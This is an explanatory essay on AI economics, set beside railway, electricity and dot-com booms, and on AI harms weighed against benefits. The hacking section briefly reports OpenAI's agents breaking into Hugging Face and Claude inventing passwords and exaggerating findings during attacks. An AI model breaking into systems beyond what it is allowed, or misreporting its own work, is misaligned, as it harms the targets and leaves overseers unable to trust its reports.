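A motive makes a warning weaker evidence, and the effect can be worked out with invented numbers. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular danger is real. A company would warn about it 90% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it were not, because warnings are good for business. After hearing the company, the reader should put the danger at:

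(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%

If an outsider would warn 60% of the time when the danger is real and only 10% of the time when it is not, the same calculation gives a 40% chance that the danger is real. If the company would issue the warning equally often either way, the reader's estimate should stay at 10%. The estimate should fall below 10% only if the company is more likely to warn about false dangers than real ones, so a selfish motive can make a warning worthless without making it evidence of safety. The same reasoning applies to executives' promises of cures.

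Readers can often check a claim instead of judging the motive behind it. OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face, and METR investigated how. Amodei's botnet forecast is less certain, but its 12 months will be over by September 2027. People will then know whether AI agents had become capable of an attack on that scale, unless governments and companies have slowed development in the meantime.

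## Comparisons with railways, electricity, the dot-com boom and earlier AI booms

Investors have often paid for new technologies before anyone knew what they would earn. In the argument about AI, critics point to the money people lost on railway and internet shares, while optimists reply that the railways and the internet are still here. A bubble is a rise in prices or investment that later earnings do not justify. *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) describes how Jeff Bezos, who built Amazon during the internet boom, distinguishes financial bubbles from industrial ones, which he thinks may do some good.

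### British railways in the 1840s

In 1845 Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway. Most supporters and opponents of faster building agreed that the country would eventually need 20,000 to 30,000 miles, about the length of its toll roads. A few enthusiasts expected more than 100,000, including Charles Mackay, who had written *Extraordinary Popular Delusions*, still the most famous book about financial manias. Andrew Odlyzko (2012), in *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*, found that Mackay's newspaper published assurances at the height of the speculation that railways rested on a "broad and secure" foundation.

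Parliament approved about 8,000 more miles, and companies built roughly half of them by the early 1850s. Between the end of 1843 and the end of 1853, investors put in about £180 million. Odlyzko compares this, relative to the size of the economy, to $5 trillion in the United States in 2012. Investors hoped for dividends of 10% a year when safe government bonds paid about 3%. But railway shares paid about 2.8% on average between 1849 and 1858, because the lines cost more to build and run, and attracted less traffic, than companies had forecast.

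Charlotte Brontë's railway shares, originally priced at £50, rose to £120 and had fallen to £20 by late 1849. Odlyzko (2010) argues in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* that investors could have known better, because reliable figures already showed that demand would be too low to produce the profits they expected. Share prices peaked in 1845, but construction spending peaked two years later at about £44 million, not far below the national government's budget. Companies had spent so much that finishing a line for a small return seemed better than abandoning it.

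Passengers and businesses gained as soon as the railway lines opened. In Tech Brew's *What history tells us about an AI bubble* (2025), Odlyzko says traffic kept growing after the crash. The historian William Quinn is more critical. He told Harford that much of Europe planned its railways centrally, while Britain's bubble left it with an inefficient network that still causes problems. Britain would have built railways without a mania, so the fair comparison is with the network that slower or better planned investment would have produced.

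Investors put about £70 million into an earlier railway mania, in the 1830s. Share prices collapsed, but people who kept their shares went on to earn more than government bonds paid. Odlyzko (2010) uses the episode in *This time is different* to show that a giant speculative boom can reward its investors. Investors in the 1840s remembered those profits and expected to repeat them, which contributed to the losses that followed.

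### Electric light and electric factories

In April 1879 the inventor Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland, Ohio, with twelve electric lamps. British companies bought the right to use his system and sold shares to the public. Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes*, report that British electrical companies attracted about £7 million in the first five months of 1882. In mid-May the main Brush company in London lost £600,000 of its value in three days. Parliament, with encouragement from gas companies, then passed a law that slowed the spread of electric lighting. London stayed dark well into the 1890s, when Paris and New York already had electric light, so the bubble probably delayed the benefits of electric lighting there.

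Factories took even longer to gain from electricity. The economic historian Paul David explained why in his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*. A steam-powered factory usually had one engine, which turned long iron shafts connected to the machines by belts. The shafts had to turn even if only one machine was in use. Owners crowded the machines into multi-storey buildings to keep them close to the engine.

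Many factories that adopted electricity early replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts that drove the machines. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then put up cheaper single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest.

In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took roughly two more decades to reach half. Productivity in American manufacturing grew about five percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and David calculated that electric motors could account for about half of the difference. Factory owners waited because they had already paid for steam factories that still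 worked, electricity was expensive at first, and architects and engineers needed time to learn how to design for it.

An office that adds a chatbot to its old procedures is much like a factory that attached an electric motor to its old shafts. But the office doesn't need a new building, and its staff can use AI on the computers they already have, so David's history doesn't imply that AI must take 40 years. Because he studied a technology that had already succeeded, his account explains why a useful technology can look disappointing for decades, but it doesn't show whether a technology that looks disappointing now will turn out to be useful.

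Investors could still lose money on electricity long after people understood its value. Samuel Insull built a huge group of American power companies with borrowed money, and when it collapsed in 1932, hundreds of thousands of shareholders lost savings, although their towns kept the power stations.

### The internet and the unused fibre

In late 2000 the writer George Gilder promised that fibre-optic cable was creating a new economy of "cornucopian radiance", according to Bloomberg's *'I Believe It's a Bubble'* (2025). Online shops had made similar promises. Goldfarb and Kirsch describe eToys, whose chief executive said the company was losing money on purpose to build its brand. In 1999 eToys took in $30 million, about as much as Toys "R" Us took in a day. Investors still valued eToys at $7.7 billion in February 2000, 35% more than Toys "R" Us, but it closed in March 2001.

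The NASDAQ Composite, an American stock index with many technology companies, rose from 1,005 in August 1995 to a peak of 5,132 in March 2000. By September 2002 it had lost nearly 77% of its value. After inflation, it did not recover until January 2018, almost 18 years after the peak, even though the internet had by then changed how most people shopped, worked and talked.

Telephone and network companies spent more than $100 billion on American fibre between 1998 and 2000, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025). Executives at WorldCom, one of the largest, had said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, but it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, the first rate multiplies traffic by about 2,000 and the second by eight, so a company that built for the faster rate would have had about 250 times the capacity it needed.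 Engineers were also learning to send far more data through each fibre, which added to the surplus. In 2001, by most estimates, companies were using less than 5% of the long-distance fibre.

Some suppliers had lent their customers the money to buy equipment. Lucent, which made telephone equipment, had promised customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees by 2000. One of those customers, Winstar, went bankrupt in April 2001, and Lucent lost hundreds of millions of dollars. Lucent's shares fell from about $84 in late 1999 to less than $1 in 2002. Today's chip makers mostly take shares in their AI customers, so a failing customer would not leave them with unpaid loans, but they would lose sales at the same time as their shares in the customer lost value.

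The fibre cables stayed in the ground, and new owners bought many networks for a fraction of what they had cost to build. *The AI Bubble Question*, by the consultancy Creative Strategies, dates the end of the fibre surplus to 2010, when demand had used it up. By then, people were using the networks to watch video.

### AI's own booms and winters

In July 1958 the US Navy demonstrated the perceptron, a system designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected it to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. In the demonstration, a computer learned after about 50 attempts to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The Navy planned to build, within about a year and for $100,000, a machine that could read and write.

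A perceptron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total is above a threshold. When the answer is wrong, it adjusts the weights. This simple version can't learn some easy rules, such as "say yes if exactly one of two lights is on". Let the weights be *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. The rule requires:

*a* > *t*, *b* > *t*, *a* + *b* ≤ *t* and 0 ≤ *t*

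The last condition covers the case where both lights are off. But if *a* and *b* are each above *t*, their sum is above 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the third condition fails. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on the limits of such machines. Extra layers remove this limit, but researchers did not yet have a good way to train them, and most funders lost interest.

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for Britain's Science Research Council and concluded that no part of the field had produced the major impact that researchers had promised. His main technical objection was that the number of possibilities grows too fast. If a program plans by trying every option and has ten options at each step, it must consider 1,000 three-step plans but 100 billion billion 20-step plans. Methods that worked on small puzzles therefore failed on realistic problems.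 Britain cut support for AI at most of its universities, and American military funders reduced theirs in the same period, known as the AI winter of the 1970s.

Funding for AI recovered in the 1980s because of expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from specialists, such as which cable to include with a particular disk drive. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one, called XCON, to check customers' orders, and reported that it saved tens of millions of dollars a year. Japan spent about $400 million on a ten-year national programme that began in 1982, and the United States increased its own funding in response. But expert systems failed on cases their rules did not cover, and a company with thousands of rules needed specialists to keep them up to date. In 1987 the market for the expensive computers that ran many of these systems collapsed, because ordinary machines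 could do the same work. Funding fell again, though many firms kept using simpler rule-based software under other names.

The earlier AI booms left behind ideas rather than cables or track. Today's deep learning networks descend from the perceptron, and they partly answer Lighthill's objection, because a trained network can pick out promising options without trying them all. Machines can now see, talk and write, about sixty years after the Navy said they would. This doesn't vindicate the Navy's forecast, because people in 1959 could not use a machine that arrived in 2022. Apart from a few firms such as Digital, users of the early systems gained very little.

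More than a billion people use AI today, and the leading companies earn billions of dollars from it. Neither was true before the two AI winters. Investors could still sharply cut funding for AI research if profits disappoint, but people would keep the models they already have, as the British kept their railways.

### Four conditions for a bubble

Goldfarb and Kirsch, who teach business at the University of Maryland, studied 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, whether or not investors had speculated on them, and then tested their conclusions on 30 more recent ones. This let them compare bubbles with ordinary successes, which many historians of bubbles can't do because they study only bubbles. They found four conditions that make a bubble more likely.

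The most important factor in speculation over a new technology is uncertainty about who will profit. In the 1920s nobody knew if the money in radio would come from broadcasting, radio sets or the equipment for making broadcasts. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932. By contrast, Goldfarb and Kirsch found no speculation over insulin, which saved the lives of many children with diabetes.

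Investors also need shares in "pure-play" companies, whose fortunes depend almost entirely on the new technology, and a story that persuades many people at once. After Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic in 1927, for example, 127 aviation companies sold shares to the public. Finally, inexperienced investors must be able to join in, which helps to explain why electric light produced a bubble in London but not in Cleveland. Wealthy local businesspeople held most of the Cleveland shares and rarely traded them. The London exchange settled trades every two weeks, so people could buy shares they could not afford and hope to sell them before they had to pay.

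AI clearly meets two of these conditions. Nobody knows whether the profits will go to chip makers, model developers, software firms or the businesses that use AI. The story about AI is also compelling, and anyone can test part of it by using a chatbot, much as investors in eToys could buy toys from the company.

The condition about pure-play companies became easier to meet in November 2026, when Anthropic's listing gave investors a very large company that does little besides AI models. Until then, most people who wanted to invest in AI models had to buy shares in companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet, which earn most of their money elsewhere. The evidence about inexperienced investors is weaker. The historian David Sicilia told Tech Brew that a new class of them had joined in, but many households own AI shares only through a pension or an index fund and didn't choose them because of a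 story about AI.

Goldfarb and Kirsch do not treat their conditions as necessary or sufficient, and some technologies that met them had no bubble. They call a boom and bust a "bubble" only if many novices took part and a clear story accompanied it, so their finding that novices and stories accompany bubbles is partly true by definition. Their evidence is more useful for judging how likely AI shares are to rise and crash than for deciding whether to call the result a bubble.

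### Frenzy, crash and wide use

The economist Carlota Perez describes a more hopeful pattern. Technology Magazine's *What is Carlota Perez's deployment framework?* (2026) summarises it as a cycle of 50 to 60 years. During the installation phase, speculators pay for new infrastructure, and bubbles and inequality grow. A crash then forces governments to regulate finance and direct money towards practical uses. During the deployment phase, the technology spreads widely and brings broad growth. Perez identifies five of these cycles: factories from the 1770s, railways from the 1830s, steel and electricity from the 1870s, oil and cars from the 1910s, and computing from the 1970s.

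People often use this pattern to argue that an AI crash would be a painful step towards a golden age. But Perez herself, in *What Is AI's Place in History?* (2024), argues that AI is part of the computing revolution, because it depends on microprocessors and the internet, and that no single technology can make a revolution. She compares AI to plastics, which transformed many industries in the 1930s but were part of the age of mass production.

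The two placements lead to different forecasts. If AI is starting a sixth revolution, the pattern predicts a crash first and wide benefits afterwards. If Perez is right, the speculative period for computing included the dot-com bubble, and AI could spread without another crash of that kind. Creative Strategies considers both readings. An investor can't learn much about the next five years from a theory that fits AI at either stage, especially one based on five cases. Perez also doesn't promise wide benefits, which she thinks depend on governments. In her view, governments have so far failed to restrain finance or steer technology towards social needs.

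Derek Thompson doubts that Perez's pattern, in which companies build too early and revenue comes too late, applies to AI. In March 2026 he called AI a rare exception because a historic rise in spending had coincided with a historic rise in revenue. He cited the payments firm Stripe, which has said that AI companies are increasing their revenue faster than any other generation of companies it has seen.

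### Size, lifespan and demand

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, stresses that AI is a physical investment in buildings, power, cooling and chips, so its cost can be compared with that of earlier booms. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP* (2026) reports his later estimates for Brookings. The British figure below is Odlyzko's £180 million over ten years divided by his range for the size of the British economy.

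| Boom | Period | Average yearly investment as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| British railways | 1844–1853 | about 3% to 4% |
| American railways | 1870–1890 | 2.24% |
| American telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 1.10% |
| American AI infrastructure (scenario) | 2025–2032 | 3.63% |

The AI figure is mostly a forecast, based on a central scenario of $10.3 trillion of spending. Van Nieuwerburgh warned that the historical figures use different methods, and that the one for American railways may be too low because it leaves out trains. British railway investment reached 7% to 10% of GDP in its peak year, 1847, so the AI scenario would not set a record on that measure.

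His model also assumes that companies will never finish about 227 gigawatts of planned data centres, or 43% of the total it covers. Similarly, Britain never built about half the railway miles that Parliament approved in the 1840s. Announced plans are therefore a poor guide to how much investors will spend.

AI equipment also wears out or becomes outdated much sooner than track or fibre. Technology companies usually spread the cost of their servers over five or six years. If one company spends $100 billion on fibre that lasts 25 years, another spends $100 billion on chips that last six, and customers arrive six years late, the fibre has 19 years of use left and the chips have none. Buildings and power connections last longer than chips, so an AI crash would leave some usable infrastructure, but less per dollar than the telecoms crash did. One advantage is that a surplus of chips would disappear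 within a few years if companies stopped buying, while unused fibre held down prices for much of a decade.

Demand is the clearest difference between AI in 2026 and fibre in 2000. Most fibre carried no traffic in 2001. Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service.

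But companies have already committed to many more data centres, and Warren and Gildea calculate that revenue must grow by 64% a year to cover those due in the next two years. For every $100 of yearly cost today, revenue must rise from $143 to about $385 over those two years. Growth of 40% a year would be exceptionally fast in most industries, but it would bring revenue to only about $280, less than three quarters of the new cost.

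### The booms that people forget

People who say that bubbles leave useful things behind usually mention railways and the internet, because those are still in use, but few mention the AI companies of the 1980s. Goldfarb and Kirsch estimate that 50,000 would-be entrepreneurs founded internet companies between 1998 and 2002, and most readers could name only a handful of those companies. Even Amazon, the usual example of success, lost more than 90% of its share value in the crash and did not pass its 1999 peak until 2009.

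Gildea studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found about 200 booms that required a physical buildout, including British bicycles in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. Three in four ended in a bust, in which share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. These figures are a better starting point for an investor than the history of Amazon. They don't measure how much users gained, and people kept riding bicycles after the bust.

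Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, ask whether AI shares are in a bubble or the market is correctly valuing a durable general-purpose technology. Investors overpaid for railways in the 1840s, even though railways were that kind of technology. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American companies kept only 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that nearly all the rest went to consumers.

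Suppose AI created $1 trillion of value a year and its builders kept 3.7% of it, Nordhaus's average. They would earn $37 billion a year and need more than 21 years to recover the $800 billion that Van Nieuwerburgh expected five companies to spend on capital projects in 2026 alone. The public would be far better off, but the chips would wear out long before the companies recovered their money. A few powerful AI companies might keep a larger share than Nordhaus's average, and his estimate is no evidence that AI will create the trillion dollars. Odlyzko told Harford that he distrusts the comparison with railways because people at least understood what railways were supposed to do.

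When a boom ends, people who never invested can lose too. The economist Paul Krugman writes that Britain fell into a nasty recession when railway spending collapsed. Quinn takes some comfort from the 1840s, when individual shareholders paid for most of the railways, because a bubble does less damage when banks stay out of it. Warren and Gildea write that much of the outside money now paying for data centres is debt. If AI companies can't repay it, the losses could spread to lenders and then to firms and households that need to borrow.

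## The harms, and how they can be weighed against the benefits

AI can harm people who have never used it or bought AI shares, through a market crash or through other people's use of it. Some of the harms, such as losing control of a very powerful system, are still only feared. Police forces, researchers and AI companies have tried to count those that have already happened, but each count is incomplete in a different way.

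### Fraud and deepfakes

The FBI reported losses from AI-related internet crime for the first time in its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). It received 22,364 AI-related complaints from the American public in 2025, with losses of about $893 million, including $632 million from investment scams. In these scams, criminals use AI to hold thousands of different conversations at once and to make realistic fake videos or recordings, known as deepfakes, of celebrities or chief executives recommending an investment. Scams in which a caller copies the voice of a relative in trouble are better known, but victims reported losing only a little over $5 million to them.

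The AI-related losses were about 4% of the $20.9 billion that people reported losing to all internet crime that year. Total losses rose by about $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025, so AI would explain only about a fifth of the increase even if none of the AI-related losses would have happened without it.

The true figure could be much higher than $893 million, because victims often can't tell that a message or profile was made by a machine. The FBI makes this point about investment scams, where only 7% of losses were in complaints that mentioned AI. Many victims also never go to the police. But the figure also includes losses by people who would have been swindled without AI, and nobody knows which error is larger.

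Some of the harm can't sensibly be measured in money. Of the AI-related complaints, 214 involved crimes against children, and the reported losses from those complaints came to only $9,866.

### Hacking

The same records contain almost no reports of AI hacking. Only 16 of more than 3,600 complaints about ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, mentioned AI, and none of those included a reported loss. This is weak evidence that criminals aren't using AI to hack, because a company whose files are locked can't see how the attacker wrote the software.

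AI companies can see more, because they can read what their customers ask for. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations and had succeeded with a few. It estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, although Claude sometimes invented passwords or exaggerated its findings. Anthropic published few details that outsiders could check. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in 2026 is better documented, but it is only one case.

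These incidents show that AI systems can carry out real attacks, but not how much such attacks cost in total. Amodei's warning of hundreds of billions of dollars of damage from a botnet is a forecast. Defenders also use AI to find and repair weaknesses, so the attacks that fail or never happen matter too, but nobody can count them.

### Emotional harm

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI. They said ChatGPT had encouraged him to depend on it and talked with him about suicide instead of getting him to stop. OpenAI denied responsibility. Several other families have brought similar cases.

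That October OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with clear signs of suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million users a week, that is about 1.2 million people. The figure measures how many vulnerable people are talking to the product, and so how much depends on its answers. It doesn't measure how many people the product has harmed, because many people have suicidal thoughts whether or not they use a chatbot, and some of these users may have got good advice.

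Researchers at MIT and OpenAI tried to measure the effect on ordinary users in a 2025 trial that randomly assigned nearly 1,000 people to different versions of ChatGPT for four weeks. People who spent more time with it each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, whichever version they had. But participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. A trial that randomly limited people's time with a chatbot would be better evidence.

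### Weaker learning

The evidence on learning is stronger, because researchers have randomly assigned students to use AI and then tested them without it. Hamsa Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania and her colleagues ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 secondary school students in Turkey, published in 2025. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and solved 48% more of the practice problems than students who had only their books and notes. When both groups sat an exam without the chatbot, the students who had practised with it scored 17% worse.

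A third group used a version that gave hints instead of answers. They did 127% better than the book group in practice and about as well in the exam, so the hints removed most of the harm but produced no lasting gain. But in a Harvard trial from the same year, physics students learned about twice as much from a purpose-built AI tutor as from a good class on the same material.

Both trials covered a few lessons in one subject, so they can't show how ten years of using AI for homework affects a child. They do show that the harm depends on how the student uses the tool. Most students have the ordinary chatbot on their phones, and a school that buys a carefully designed tutor can't make them use the tutor at home.

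### Lists of incidents

Several organisations keep lists of AI failures and abuses. The best known, the AI Incident Database, relies mainly on news reports. Stanford's AI Index used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before. The rise may reflect more harm, more people using AI or more journalists writing about it. A mistaken arrest and a fake advertisement shown to millions of people can each count as one incident. Such lists help people learn what can go wrong, but dividing the number of incidents by the number of users would not give a meaningful rate of harm.

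### Electricity, phones and computers

Other costs fall on people through the price of things they buy. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World, an energy news site. Asianet Newsable reported in November 2026 that the International Energy Agency expects them to use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI accounting for about three quarters of the increase. AI would use nearly 390 terawatt-hours more than in 2025, which is more than Britain consumes in a year. The agency's forecast allows for delays in connecting data centres to the grid and for some planned ones never opening.

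The effect of data centres on electricity bills depends on where people live. The official monitor of PJM, the grid that serves 13 states in the eastern half of the United States, estimated in 2025 that data centres had added $9.3 billion to what customers would pay for one year's guaranteed generating capacity. That is about ten times the losses from AI-related fraud in the FBI's records. But researchers at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that between 2019 and 2024, prices tended to rise less in states where demand for electricity grew more, because more customers shared the fixed cost of power lines. The two findings are compatible because a new customer lowers everybody's bills while there is spare capacity and raises them when there is not.

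AI data centres also compete with phone and computer makers for memory chips. Android Authority reported in December that the market research firm IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026, and shipments of both phones and PCs to fall by about 14%. IDC expects makers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Part of the rise in the average price comes from selling fewer cheap phones, so the price of an expensive phone may rise by much less than 29%, while people who can afford only a cheap one may have to go without.

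### What people would need to be paid

One way to compare these harms with AI's benefits is to put both in dollars. That is difficult for the benefits too, because most people pay nothing for chatbots. Economists measure such benefits as consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to its users and what they pay for it. For a free service, researchers can estimate it by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give the service up.

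In August 2025 Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI had given Americans about $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024, while its leading makers took in about $7 billion of American revenue from it (Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes the passage). Collis gives the calculation in a set of slides:

82.3 million users × $98 a month × 12 months ≈ $97 billion

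The $98 comes from a survey by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) in *What is Generative AI Worth?* They offered each person one randomly chosen sum, from $1 to $500, to give up all AI chatbots for a month. The share of people who refuse each sum gives a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average value. For example, if 60% of users would accept any payment and 40% would accept no less than $100, the average value is $40.

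The average value per user rose to $124.50 in March 2026 and the number of users grew, so the estimated surplus reached $172 billion a year. By July the estimate was $183 billion, although the average per user had fallen slightly since March (Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*).

The typical user values chatbots far less than the average suggests. In March 2026 half of users would have accepted about $11 to go without them for a month. About 12% refused even $500, and the researchers counted them as if $500 were their limit. Those people contribute about $60 of the $124.50 average, so the result depends heavily on a small group. The estimate is too low if some of them would have held out for $2,000, and too high if they refused because the question was hypothetical.

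Brynjolfsson also has a commercial interest in AI because he co-founded a consulting firm that advises on it, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. But the researchers published their questions and method, so a sceptic can repeat the survey and actually pay people to give up their chatbots.

The $172 billion is about 190 times the fraud losses in the FBI's report. If the true losses were 20 times the reported ones, the surplus would still be nearly ten times the losses. But this doesn't show that AI does more good than harm overall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their analysis doesn't fully measure welfare, because it leaves out effects such as addiction and the loss of expertise. It also leaves out harm to other people. If a swindler would need $500 to give up his chatbot, that $500 is added to the surplus, but his victims' losses aren't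 subtracted.

### Harmful uses that raise GDP

Daron Acemoglu makes a related objection to measuring AI's benefits by GDP. Some of the new activities AI makes possible, such as deepfakes, misleading advertisements and automated hacking, could raise measured output while leaving people worse off. If hackers get better tools and a company spends $1 million on AI software to keep them out, the $1 million adds to GDP, but the company is no safer.

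Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) puts numbers on this idea, using a study of Instagram and TikTok by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues. They found that people would pay to use these apps as long as everyone else did, but would prefer that nobody used them, themselves included. Acemoglu takes the study to imply that the apps bring in about $53 of revenue per user each month while reducing welfare by about $19. If harmful uses of AI had the same ratio and added 2% to GDP, the loss would be:

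2% × (19 ÷ 53) ≈ 0.72%

In that case, the official figures would show a 2% gain while people were as badly off as if their consumption had fallen by 0.72%. Acemoglu calls this estimate "very speculative" and leaves it out of his main forecast.

Critics object that Acemoglu has no evidence that AI resembles social media. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post about his paper, argues that people aren't using image generators they wish didn't exist just because their friends use them. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* adds that he estimates the harm from bad new uses but not the benefit from good ones.

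They are right that the numbers are an illustration and not a forecast. Most people in the consumer surplus survey used chatbots to find information or get practical advice, and neither looks like a trap. In some uses, though, the trap is real, and the survey would count a harm as a benefit. Suppose 100 people apply for one job, all use a chatbot to polish their letters, and each would want $20 to give it up alone, because the other 99 would still have theirs. The survey would record a benefit of $2,000, but if all 100 gave it up together, somebody would still get the job and the rest would be no worse off. Researchers could test for this by also asking people how much they would want if everyone else gave up AI too, which is how Bursztyn and colleagues found the trap in social media.

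### How much catastrophic risk growth would justify

Neither consumer surplus nor GDP can account for the largest feared harm, human extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculated how much of that risk people should accept in return for faster growth. He supposed that advanced AI would raise everyone's consumption by 10% a year, about five times the usual rate, but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year of use. He says he made up the risk figure to illustrate the calculation.

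The sum needs a price for a year of life. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, which comes to about $250,000 for each of the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. Another year of AI is then worthwhile if:

*yearly risk of extinction* × *value of a year of life* < *yearly growth*

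With a 1% risk, the cost is 6% of consumption (1% × 6) and the gain is 10%, so people should go ahead. With a 2% risk, the cost is 12%, and they should never start.

People who go ahead should also stop at some point. As they get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them, and being alive to enjoy what they have matters more. With a 1% risk, they should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the cost then equals the gain. How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much. Jones gets these results:

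| γ | Years of AI growth | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

The growth rate and the yearly risk are the same in every row. Of two people who agreed on everything about the technology, one could therefore accept a one-in-three chance of extinction and the other only one in fifty, just because they valued wealth differently. Many economists think γ is above 1, which favours caution. Jones finds that even infinite consumption would then justify little risk, about 7% if γ is 2, because there is a limit to how much consumption can improve people's lives.

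Longer lives raise the acceptable risk more than greater wealth does. In a second version of the model, people face the risk only once, when they adopt the technology. If AI brings 10% growth but no medical progress and γ is 2, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. If it also halves the death rate, so that people live to 200 instead of 100, they should accept up to 29%. This is because extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra dollars do, and because both the risk and the reward are then counted in lives.

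Promises of cures therefore matter to more people than investors. Amodei has predicted a human lifespan of about 150 years as well as serious dangers from AI. By Jones's reasoning, anyone who believes the medical forecast has a much stronger reason to tolerate those dangers. If the forecast is exaggerated, it justifies less risk than it appears to.

Jones's model also leaves out the options of waiting until the technology is safer or spending money to make it safer. It treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people would consider the first worse, because the survivors of the second could rebuild and have children.

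In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) argues that people who value a life at $10 million should be willing to pay $100,000 each to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than a year's output per person. He concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of the cases he considered, even if future generations are given no weight. Gilson (2026) reports that the best level of spending averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP over 10 million simulations with different assumptions. In about a third of them it was zero, because the risk was negligible or the money would have done nothing to reduce it. Only research into whether safety measures work could show which kind of case applies.

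### Who gains, what can be undone and what has not arrived

A total in dollars treats one person's gain as making up for another's loss, but the gains and losses often go to different people. Frequent users get the most from chatbots, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, while people over 60 filed 14% of the AI-related complaints to the FBI and suffered 39% of the losses. The owners of power stations receive the extra money that households near data centres pay. A government could tax the winners to compensate the losers, but nobody has set up a scheme to do so, and until one exists the losers have good reason to reject the total.

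Another question is who decides. SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an account of Jones's work from a Stanford research institute, quotes his worry that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. People in poor countries might also tolerate more, because an extra thousand dollars is worth more to them, but today the entrepreneurs make the choice without them.

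Harms that can't be reversed are a reason to wait, even when a simple sum favours going ahead. Suppose a new system would bring $10 billion of benefits a year for ten years, but has a 10% chance of doing permanent damage worth $250 billion. The expected gain from releasing it now is $75 billion (100 − 0.1 × 250). If one more year of testing would reveal whether the system is dangerous, waiting gives up a year's benefits but means the system is released only if it is safe, so the expected gain rises to $81 billion (0.9 × 90). Waiting is worse if the test would reveal little, or if the damage could be repaired cheaply, as it often can be when a chatbot's maker can correct a fault overnight.

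Delay also harms people, though they are harder to identify. If a drug that AI helped design would save 10,000 lives a year, delaying it by a year would mean 10,000 more deaths, none of which would appear in an incident database. Consumer surplus also leaves out such future benefits, because it counts only what people get from chatbots now. Nor does it include benefits to people who don't use the product, such as a pedestrian whom a Waymo car avoided hitting.

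These missing benefits are easy to exaggerate. A harm that has already happened is certain, but a cure expected in ten years may never come, so its value should be multiplied by the chance that it will. People who argue over hype disagree about that chance. Feared harms, including Amodei's botnet, should be weighted in the same way.

### Present harm and future catastrophe

Coyne and other critics think that focusing on future catastrophe draws attention away from people AI is harming now. A company can discuss a danger ten years away more comfortably than a lawsuit it faces this year. Jones's proposal could also take money away from dealing with present harms. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, and a government that spent it on preventing extinction would have less for fraud victims or schools.

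There is little evidence that warnings about extreme AI risks draw attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi's survey experiments found no such effect among the public, though institutions may behave differently. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 largely because of extreme risks. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, gave it a new team to work on crimes such as fraud and child abuse, and said it would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The government's political priorities explain this decision to take on some present harms and drop others better than a shortage of attention does.

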